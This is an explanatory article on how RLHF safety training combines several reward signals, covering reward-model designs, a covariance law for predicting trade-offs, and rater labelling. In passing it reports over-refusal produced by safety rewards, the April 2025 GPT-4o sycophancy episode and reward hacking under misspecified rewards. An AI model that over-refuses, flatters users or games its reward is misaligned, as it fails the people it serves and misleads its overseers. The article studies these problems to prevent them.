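# Independent reward models or one combined reward in safety training

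## Reward models and the places where several goals can be merged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers is better. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer to a prompt. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The model being adjusted is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

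People want an answer to have several qualities at once. A quality that someone can score on its own is called a dimension. Suppose a team wants its general assistant to give safer answers to risky medical questions, such as questions about overdoses or about stopping a prescription. Safety on those questions is the target dimension. Helpfulness and warmth are non-target qualities, which the training run should leave unharmed whether or not any reward model scores them.

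A policy that refuses every medical question gives no dangerous medical advice, but it also fails most of the people who asked. Declining or hedging on a request that the model could have answered safely is called over-refusal. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that would not explain how to kill a Linux process. The team therefore needs a training signal that reflects more than one quality, and it has to decide where to combine those qualities into a single number.

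### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a judgment of which answer is better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so any model of their preferences has to allow for noise.

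The Bradley–Terry model does this by treating each verdict as a matter of chance. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes no probability, and the scores have no natural zero. (OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.) A safety score of 2 from one reward model therefore doesn't represent the same amount as a warmth score of 2 from another.

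To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. The training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and pushes harder when the order is wrong than when it is already right. The resulting reward models are imprecise. In a test reported in the InstructGPT paper, they predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those of other labellers.

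### From a score to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y an answer that the policy has written, π the policy now and π₀ the model from which training started. The second term is the drift penalty. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If an answer has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

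The penalty exists because the reward model approximates human judgement and goes wrong on text unlike its training data. Lambert describes policies that degenerated into repeated text or switched languages. But the penalty protects non-target qualities only crudely. It applies to any change in the probabilities, so it penalises a colder tone as much as a corrected dosage if the two shift the probabilities equally. OpenAI, for example, trained InstructGPT with a drift penalty, but performance on some public language benchmarks still fell, and the developers mixed ordinary next-word training back in to restore it.

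Most of this work uses one of two algorithms, both of which turn rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an answer scored than expected from the policy's other answers, and it determines how strongly training reinforces that answer.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the expected reward with an extra network, the value function, which predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that did come minus the prediction. Training makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. PPO also limits each update by comparing the token's new probability with its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it further. With a margin of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage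 that has already become 20% more probable gets no further push from that batch. The method takes a lot of memory. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and GRPO limits each policy update in the same way as PPO.

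In their ordinary form, both algorithms take one reward per answer. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that a developer with several preference signals must therefore combine them into one before training begins. The medical team has three signals to combine.

### Three designs for the reward model

The team can arrange its scoring in three ways:

```
Independent reward models
  prompt + answer → network 1 → safety score
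  prompt + answer → network 2 → helpfulness score
  prompt + answer → network 3 → warmth score

Multi-head reward model
                                     ┌→ safety score
  prompt + answer → shared network  ─┼→ helpfulness score
                                     └→ warmth score

Joint reward model
  prompt + answer → one network → one score
```

Independent reward models have separate weights, and each learns from labels for one dimension, so a warmth label cannot alter the safety model. A multi-head reward model also produces a score per dimension, but its outputs share a network, so every label changes weights that the other scores depend on. A joint reward model has one output and learns from labels for several dimensions mixed together.

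### Four places to merge

The diagram shows only one of the decisions. Goals can be merged at four points, the first before any network exists.

A rater can merge several goals herself when she judges which of two replies is better. For example, she might compare two replies to someone who has taken a double dose of painkillers, one correct but stiff and the other kind but vague about the danger. She weighs these qualities but records only a single verdict, so nobody can later tell whether safety or warmth decided it. Her instructions strongly affect how she weighs them. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because these were what the developers really cared about. The reward model thus learned a different trade-off from the one the developers used to judge the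 policy. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, treats the number of objectives a judge scores as a separate design choice from who does the judging.

Merging can also happen in the reward model's weights, when raters label each dimension separately but the developer trains one model on the pooled labels. Suppose safety labels favour a stiff reply and warmth labels favour a kind one. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the proportion of labels on each side. With equal numbers of labels, the two replies get the same score. With two safety labels for every warmth label, the stiff reply scores higher by log 2, or about 0.7. The trade-off between safety and warmth therefore depends on how many labels of each kind the team happened to buy, and few teams would choose that trade-off on purpose.

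The third place to merge goals is in a formula applied to finished scores. Any rule that turns several scores into one number is a scalarisation, and the usual one is a weighted sum. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes this method, which multiplies each of N reward functions by its weight, adds the products and trains the policy on the total. Production systems also combine scores this way. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the language model Kimi k1.5, whose training reward combined automatic correctness checks, a learned reward model and a length term with an explicit weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes other rules, such as strict priority orders and constraints.

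Finally, developers can delay the merge until the policy update. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid control, gives the clearest account of the options. It compares adding the rewards with two later merges. In the first, each goal keeps its own value function and advantage, and the algorithm adds the advantages. In the second, the algorithm also applies PPO's limit on the step to each goal separately before it adds anything. A later merge changes the result only if a nonlinear step comes before it, such as dividing by the spread of each reward or limiting each goal's step. If an advantage were only a score minus a group average, adding advantages would give exactly the same result as adding rewards.

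Language-model researchers have adopted the same idea. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a secondary reward to reorder answers that the primary reward treats alike, but never to rank an answer the primary reward disfavours above one it favours. *ORPG* (2026) keeps a separate objective and gradient for each reward, though the tested version handles only two rewards. A few methods go further and train separate policies. *SMOPD* (2026), for example, trains one teacher model per reward and then distils the teachers into a single student.

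"Separate or combined" is therefore four choices, and a team can merge the goals at some points while keeping them separate at others. It might hire different raters for each quality, train three independent reward models on their labels, and then add the three scores with equal weights. The goals stay separate until that last step, but the policy still trains on one number. An answer that scores 4 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 1 for warmth gets a total of 6, as does an answer that scores 2 for each, so the two receive the same advantage in a GRPO group. A comparison between "separate" and "combined" training is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four merges the experimenter changed.

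A team can change the weights in its formula and train the policy again, but if raters balanced the goals within single verdicts, the team has to collect new labels to change that balance.

### The older debate about a single reward

Reinforcement learning researchers debated a more general version of this question before it became a practical matter for language models. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They treated reward as a single number and held that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. One of them, Richard Sutton, had said more bluntly in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

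Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a linear weighting restricts which trade-offs an agent can reach, and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. They added that an agent that tracks its rewards separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that when something goes wrong, its operators can see which trade-off caused the problem.

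*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gave exact conditions under which maximising one reward can express a goal. Goals with a hard limit can fail these conditions. One of them, independence, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. Suppose the goal is to keep average safety at 0 or above and, within that limit, to maximise helpfulness. Option A (safety 0, helpfulness 1) beats option B (safety −1, helpfulness 3) because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed half and half with option C (safety 1, helpfulness 0), both mixtures meet the limit, and the preference flips to B's mixture because it is more helpful (1.5 against 0.5).

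Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a related result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if that ranking amounts to a linear weighting of the objectives. The result covers rankings by a policy's average scores, so a team can still reward each answer by, say, the lower of its safety and helpfulness scores, which is an ordinary single reward. It also concerns the ranking of all policies, including mediocre ones. If a team only wants one chosen policy to rank first, Skalse and Abate note that some single reward will achieve this, at least when that policy is deterministic and does not change over time.

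Much of the dispute, though not all of it, applies to the medical team. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argues for several objectives on safety grounds. A reader objected in the comments that a list of scores passed through a formula is still one objective, only a more complicated one. That seems right. But the same reader added that, unlike a single score, separate scores let a person inspect each one and change the formula while the system runs. Both would be useful to the medical team. If warmth falls halfway through training, the team can see the fall in the three separate scores even while the total is still rising, and can raise the weight on warmth without collecting new labels.

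## Why training for safety can lower other qualities, and how to predict it

Safety training often makes a model worse at something else. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes how models usually become less helpful on harmless requests as they get better at resisting malicious ones. Using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason about a user's intent only partly fixes this.

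Safety training can also damage skills that have little to do with safety. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on examples of safe behaviour. Its average accuracy on reasoning problems fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, 21.1% or 18.5%, depending on which of three safety datasets they used. When they refined the worst dataset to be closer to the model's own distribution of text, accuracy was 48.7%. The model learned by imitating examples, not by raising a reward, but the results still suggest that the loss can vary widely between training methods with the same safety goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

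When a team trains with reward models, it can also run a short calculation on the starting model's answers to estimate which qualities the first updates will raise and which they will lower.

### The covariance law

The calculation comes from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. Take a single prompt. The policy π gives each possible answer y a probability π(y), and training tries to raise some number s(y), which may be one reward or a combination of several. A small update looks for a new policy that does well on

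(average of s under the new policy) − (1/η) · KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

where η is the step size. A small η makes movement expensive, so the policy changes little. The best new policy multiplies each old probability by an exponential factor:

π⁺(y) = π(y) · e^(η s(y)) / Z

This follows from setting the derivative to zero. At the best policy, log(π⁺(y)/π(y)) equals η s(y) plus the same constant for every answer. The divisor Z absorbs that constant and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

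When η is small, e^(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, and Z is close to 1 + ηs̄, where s̄ is the average of s under the old policy. The formula then simplifies to

π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

An answer gains probability in proportion to its lead over the average. Now take any quality m with a score r_m(y), whether or not that score is part of s. Its average changes by η times the average of r_m(y) · (s(y) − s̄), and that second average is by definition the covariance of r_m and s:

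change in average r_m ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with a high r_m tend to have a high s. Training then favours answers that are good by that quality's measure, so the quality rises. If answers with a high r_m tend to have a low s, the covariance is negative and the quality falls. With many prompts, the change is the average of the covariances computed within each prompt. Lu and Jiang show that the law still holds under the step limits in PPO and GRPO, as long as those limits discard only a small part of the update.

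If s is a weighted sum of scores with weights λ_j, the covariance splits into the same weighted sum:

Cov(r_m, s) = Σ_j λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

One of these terms is λ_m times the variance of r_m, which is never negative. Rewarding a quality therefore pushes it up, but the quality can still fall if the other terms add up to a larger negative number.

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that chooses between two answers, one good and one bad by the standard of quality m. If p is the probability of the bad answer, then

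Cov(r_m, s) = p(1 − p) · (r_good − r_bad) · (s_good − s_bad)

When s is higher for the bad answer, the last two factors have opposite signs and the covariance is negative. Each update adds η(s_bad − s_good) to the log-odds of the bad answer, so its probability approaches 1. Suppose quality m is warmth, the bad answer is accurate but cold, and the policy initially gives it 10% of the time. If each update adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the policy gives the cold answer 45% of the time after five updates and 86% after ten. The factor p(1 − p) starts at 0.09 and peaks at 0.25, so warmth falls nearly three times as fast when the two answers are equally likely as it does at the start. A covariance near zero before training is therefore weak evidence that warmth will last if the covariance is small only because the bad answer is still rare.

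### Four answers about a sedative

Real policies have more than two options, and a good answer is often among them. Suppose a user asks the medical assistant how to stop a prescribed sedative quickly, which can be dangerous. The policy is equally likely to give any of four answers:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: risks explained, with a useful next step | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
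| C: curt refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D: vague reply | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To find the covariance of safety and helpfulness, subtract each column's average, multiply the two results for each answer, and average the products. Safety gives −0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, and helpfulness gives 0.4, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.2. The products are −0.20, 0.04, −0.12 and 0, which average −0.07. The same arithmetic fills in the rest, with variances on the diagonal:

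| | Safety | Helpfulness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.095 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Helpfulness | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Warmth | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

If the team trains on safety alone, the first row gives the forecast. With η = 1, safety should rise from 0.70 to about 0.80, while helpfulness falls from 0.50 to 0.43 and warmth from 0.50 to 0.48. The exact exponential formula gives 0.78, 0.44 and 0.48, so the approximation is decent even though the step is not small. The curt refusal, answer C, gains the most, going from 25% of answers to 32%, because it has the highest safety score. That is enough to produce over-refusal, even though nobody rewarded refusing as such.

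Now suppose the team trains on a × safety + helpfulness, and has to choose a. The law gives each quality's rate of change per unit of η:

| Quality | Rate of change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.095a − 0.07 | rises only if a is above about 0.74 |
| Helpfulness | 0.10 − 0.07a | falls if a is above about 1.43 |
| Warmth (unscored) | 0.06 − 0.02a | falls if a is above 3 |

When the safety weight a is 0.5, the run makes the model less safe, even though the safety scores are perfectly accurate. Across these four answers, helpfulness varies about as much as safety and is strongly negatively correlated with it (−0.72), so a weight of 0.5 is too small. When a is between 0.74 and 1.43, all three qualities rise. This is possible despite the negative correlation because answer B does well on both safety and helpfulness.

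The covariance between safety and warmth is symmetric, so if training for safety would make a model less warm, training for warmth would make it less safe. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found this kind of tradeoff when they trained chatbots to sound warmer. The chatbots became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

### A score protects a quality only if training uses it

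Warmth has no weight in that objective, but it still rises when a is below 3 because it tends to accompany helpfulness. When a is above 3, it falls. Merely recording scores from a separate warmth model, however accurate, does not change how fast warmth falls. A separate reward model protects a quality only if its score is used in the objective, in a constraint on the run, or in a rule for stopping it.

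If warmth is added to the sum with a weight of 1, warmth rises for any a up to 5.5, and helpfulness rises for any a up to about 2.29. But safety then rises only if a is above 0.95, up from 0.74, because warmth covaries negatively with safety.

Training can greatly raise or lower qualities that the reward doesn't score. Lu and Jiang trained a small model on maths problems, rewarding one quality at a time. When they rewarded only correct answers, the clarity score rose from 0.03 to 0.89, though the correctness and clarity scores both required the final answer to appear in a marked box. When they rewarded only brevity, the model's answers shrank to about two tokens, and none were correct or clear.

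*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the worst case. In its model, people value several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and an agent is rewarded for only some. If the agent's optimisation settles at a fixed point, every unrewarded attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could reduce an unrewarded attribute slightly, use the freed resources to improve a rewarded one, and score higher. The theorem assumes that such a swap is always available, which seems too strong for written answers, since making answer B colder would not obviously make it safer. A drift penalty also stops training well before this limit. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about long runs with a weak penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective as the agent changes the world, which requires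 someone to keep monitoring the unrewarded attributes.

OpenAI had a public failure of this sort in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The covariance law suggests that the new signal favoured agreeable answers and that its term in the sum outweighed the term that had been penalising them, though OpenAI published no figures that could confirm this.

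No stopping rule caught the problem either. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because test results were good and trial users reacted positively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

### Testing for conflict before training

A team can apply the law before training anything, because it requires only sampled answers and their scores. The team might draw 16 answers from the starting model to each of several hundred prompts, then score every answer on every quality it cares about, including those it does not plan to reward. It would then compute the covariances between the scores for each prompt and average them over prompts. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, computes a similar within-prompt covariance during training and uses it to adjust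 the weights.

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the covariances have to be computed separately for each prompt. Suppose every answer to a question about vitamins scores well on safety and helpfulness, and every answer to a question about overdoses scores worse on both. If the team pools all the answers, the two qualities seem to rise together, even if they conflict within each question.

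The team can multiply the table of covariances by any set of weights to predict their effect without retraining. This shows whether any acceptable weights would raise every quality. The team can also check the riskiest prompts separately, since an average may hide what happens on them. A team that uses GRPO should replace s with the advantage, because dividing by each group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts.

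Strong conflict seems to be common. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured it on answers from models not yet trained on either reward. On two public datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, the rank correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness scores was about −0.65, and the two reward models put a pair of answers in the same order only 26% of the time. Humour and helpfulness conflicted less, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.43. On a summarisation task, a model of readers' preferences and a model of faithfulness ranked answers almost independently. Rank correlations don't measure the size of the score differences, so a team choosing weights also needs the covariances.

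The same samples can also give a rough forecast of where training ends. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), the ideal result of training with a drift penalty has the same exponential form as a single update. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(s/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. The team can therefore estimate each quality at the end of training by averaging it over the sampled answers, with each answer weighted by e^(s/β).

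In the sedative example, the first-order law predicts that helpfulness will fall whether a is 2 or 8, but the outcomes are opposite. With a at 2, helpfulness does fall at first, from 0.50 to 0.48 when β is 1, but it reaches 0.69 when β is 0.1 because the policy then gives answer B almost exclusively. With a at 8, helpfulness drops to 0.17 as the policy converges on the curt refusal. The weighted forecast has weaknesses too, because at low β it depends almost entirely on a handful of sampled answers, and it leaves out any answer that the starting model did not happen to produce.

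### Where the forecast goes wrong

Lu and Jiang checked the law against real training runs, with mixed results. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness (which they approximated by word count) had an average covariance barely above zero, and the covariance was negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 while compliance with instructions rose by 0.19. This roughly matches the law, and it shows that even a covariance near zero is a warning sign that a quality may decline.

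On a summarisation task, however, a score for covering the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, although its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. On a programming task, the pass rate fell from 0.57 to 0.42 with almost no negative covariances. Lu and Jiang attribute these failed predictions to the law describing only one small training step, when a run takes hundreds. They also averaged their covariances over the course of training, so even the successful case does not show that covariances measured before training would have predicted the result. Their runs provide little evidence about safety, because their harmlessness score, which came from a classifier of toxic language, was already 0.999 before training and could hardly improve.

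The signs can change because each covariance depends on which answers the policy currently gives. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found a related drift in four simulated environments by comparing the reward agents were trained on with the reward their designers wanted. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, yet agents still raised the training reward at the expense of the intended one, and the correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training. A team should therefore repeat the test on fresh answers at intervals during the run.

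Random errors in the scores can also distort the test, because they inflate a score's variance. A constant error, the example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), changes no covariance. If the safety model in the sedative example makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the measured variance of safety rises from 0.095 to 0.135, and the smallest weight that seems to raise safety drops from 0.74 to 0.52. A team that chose a weight of 0.6 would then expect safety to improve, but true safety would fall. To guard against this, the team can score the sampled answers a second time, with different raters or a separately trained model, and compute the covariance between the planned objective and the second score. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent of each other, they cancel out on average.

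Errors that depend on the kind of answer are worse, because they distort the training as well as the test. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that independent errors do not cause over-optimisation if extreme errors are rare enough, but that errors related to true quality can. Its example is a score that is correct on average at every level of quality but noisy only for middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. Gans models the reward as a mix of true quality and a spurious feature, and shows that training also favours the spurious feature, more so as the drift penalty weakens. For instance, if the safety and helpfulness models both overrate long answers, the shared error adds a positive covariance between their scores and can hide a real conflict between safety and helpfulness.

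The law also doesn't cover prompts outside the training set. Its derivation assumes that training can adjust each prompt's answers separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. A policy that learns to refuse the sedative question may also start refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, even though it received no reward on that question. The team has to test the trained model on such questions to find out.

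## Labelling one quality at a time

A team collecting judgments for its reward models can ask which answer is better overall, or ask separately which is safer and which is more helpful. Only separate judgments let the team decide later how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

### How well raters agree

The best-known evidence for asking raters separate questions comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method for training a model to be helpful within a limit on harm. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the safety comparisons. When the researchers asked for one overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65%. Two raters choosing at random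 would agree half the time, so agreement exceeded chance by about 12 points for the overall question, 19 for helpfulness and 17 for safety.

The researchers also inspected a 10% sample of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The overall labels covered only answers from the first of three training rounds. The researchers also used 90% as their threshold for accepting a batch of labels, so the high approval rate partly reflects that requirement.

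*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset from an overlapping team, also collected separate rankings, but its raters agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as Safe RLHF's figure for a single overall label. Asking separate questions therefore does not guarantee better agreement, and some of Safe RLHF's gain may have come from its raters or their training. The BeaverTails raters agreed more often (81.68%) on whether an answer was safe at all.

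Raters can also find it unnatural to judge each quality separately. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, accurate instructions for making methamphetamine count as helpful, however harmful they are. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that raters might struggle with this separation, so they wrote guides with worked examples. They also tested about 200 candidate raters and kept 70.

### Llama 2's separate guidelines and extra label

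Meta kept the two questions further apart when it built the chat version of Llama 2, a language model with downloadable weights. A rater wrote a prompt, compared two answers to it, and recorded which was better and by how much, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). For helpfulness, Meta asked raters to judge how well an answer met the request. For safety, it asked them to write prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and to choose the safer reply.

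Meta's helpfulness and safety labels therefore came from different prompts, whereas Safe RLHF's raters judged the same pairs of answers on both qualities. Meta's design let it apply each set of guidelines to the prompts where they mattered. But its labels can't be used to measure how often the safer answer to a prompt was also the less helpful one.

Meta's safety data also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of pairs the preferred answer was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Comparisons alone would not have identified that last group, because they record only which answer the rater preferred. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a team needs a label of this kind to know whether an answer is acceptable. Meta left out pairs in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer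 the safer answer. This made the labels consistent but removed cases that might have shown where raters misread the guidelines.

### What happens when the labels are pooled

A team can collect separate labels for each quality and still lose most of the benefit by training one reward model on all of them. The proportion of each kind of label then determines the trade-off between the qualities, and pooling the labels also hides how bad the worse answer is.

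Suppose answer X gives full instructions for stopping a sedative quickly and answer Y explains the risks. X scores 2 points higher than Y on helpfulness and 6 points lower on safety. Half the labels come from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging safety, and each group follows its own Bradley–Terry curve. The chance that a randomly chosen label favours X is the average of the two curves:

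P = ½ σ(2) + ½ σ(−6) = ½ (0.881 + 0.002) = 0.442

A joint reward model fits this probability with a single score gap, log(P / (1 − P)), which is about −0.235. If X were far more dangerous, with a safety gap of −12, the second term would fall from 0.002 to almost nothing. P would hardly change, and the combined gap would be about −0.240. An equally weighted sum of separate scores would move from −2 to −5:

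| Safety gap (helpfulness gap +2) | Gap learned from pooled labels | Equally weighted separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.20 | −1 |
| −6 | −0.235 | −2 |
| −12 | −0.240 | −5 |

The pooled gap cannot fall below −0.240, however dangerous X becomes, because the safety raters have at most half the votes and already cast nearly all of them against X. Suppose X and Y begin training equally likely and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1. The ideal policy trained on the pooled score still gives X about 9% of the time when the safety gap is −6, and about 8% when it is −12. If trained on the separate scores, it would almost never give X.

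This calculation covers a single pair. A real reward model also learns from other comparisons, such as those between X and other unsafe answers, which can reveal more about how dangerous X is. The right-hand column is also idealised, because a separate safety model could not tell a safety gap of −6 from one of −12 using a few labels on one pair either. About one safety label in 400 favours X at −6, and about one in 160,000 at −12. This is a good reason to ask raters how much safer an answer is, as Meta did.

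The effect also doesn't arise when each rater weighs both qualities before giving one verdict. If she weights them equally and her choices follow a Bradley–Terry curve on the combined score, she prefers X with probability σ(−2) in the first case and σ(−5) in the second, and the joint model can learn the full gap. The effect comes from mixing verdicts based on different criteria, which can happen unintentionally if some raters take "better" to mean "safer" and others take it to mean "more useful".

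### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, her mood, or the criterion she was using. They proved that when labels affected by hidden context are pooled, the Bradley–Terry loss combines them using the Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

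The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score r(a) is zero, which means that the model predicts exactly as many wins for the answer as raters gave it:

average over b of P(a over b) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is the Borda count, and the right side rises with r(a), so answers with higher Borda counts get higher scores. The result assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

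In the earlier sedative example, answer A gives full instructions, answer B explains the risks and offers a useful next step, and answer C is a curt refusal. Safety raters rank them C, B, A, and helpfulness raters rank them A, B, C. If raters always follow their criterion and each group supplies half the labels, every answer wins half its comparisons. All three get the same score, although B is nearly the best on safety and good on helpfulness. If the pool also contains the vague reply D, B wins two thirds of its comparisons while A and C still win half, so B's lead depends on whether the pool includes an answer worse than B. A's score would be the same even if its instructions were lethal, because safety raters already rank it last.

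Separate reward models alone would not fix this example. If every rater is perfectly consistent, a safety model learns the order C, B, A but not how far apart the answers are, so adding its scores to the helpfulness scores can produce the same tie. The team could still reweight the scores, but evidence of how much the answers differ has to come from raters who disagree more often when answers are close, a graded scale, or a safe/unsafe label.

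Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling is harmless when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, because the learned order then matches the order of average quality. Conflict between safety and helpfulness does not meet this condition, because it affects dangerous requests far more than requests for a recipe. The researchers showed that, in general, no method can always recover average quality from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

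They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, and measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 with both together. A team could use the same method to check whether its raters used different criteria.

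Mixing the two kinds of labels also affected safety. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. But the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the combined model did so 68.2% of the time. A team that no longer knows which question each label answered can still reduce harmful preferences with the range-predicting model. In one version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut them from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

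### Later work on the Borda result

Later papers have mostly accepted the theorem and examined how much harm follows from it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, although most people prefer blue. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) is more reassuring. It proves that the average quality of the Borda winner can fall short of the best available answer by at most a factor of about 1.2 when raters' choices depend only weakly on quality (a logistic steepness of 1), and about 9 when they depend on it strongly (a steepness of 6). Noisy raters do less damage here because their inconsistency carries information about the size of a difference.

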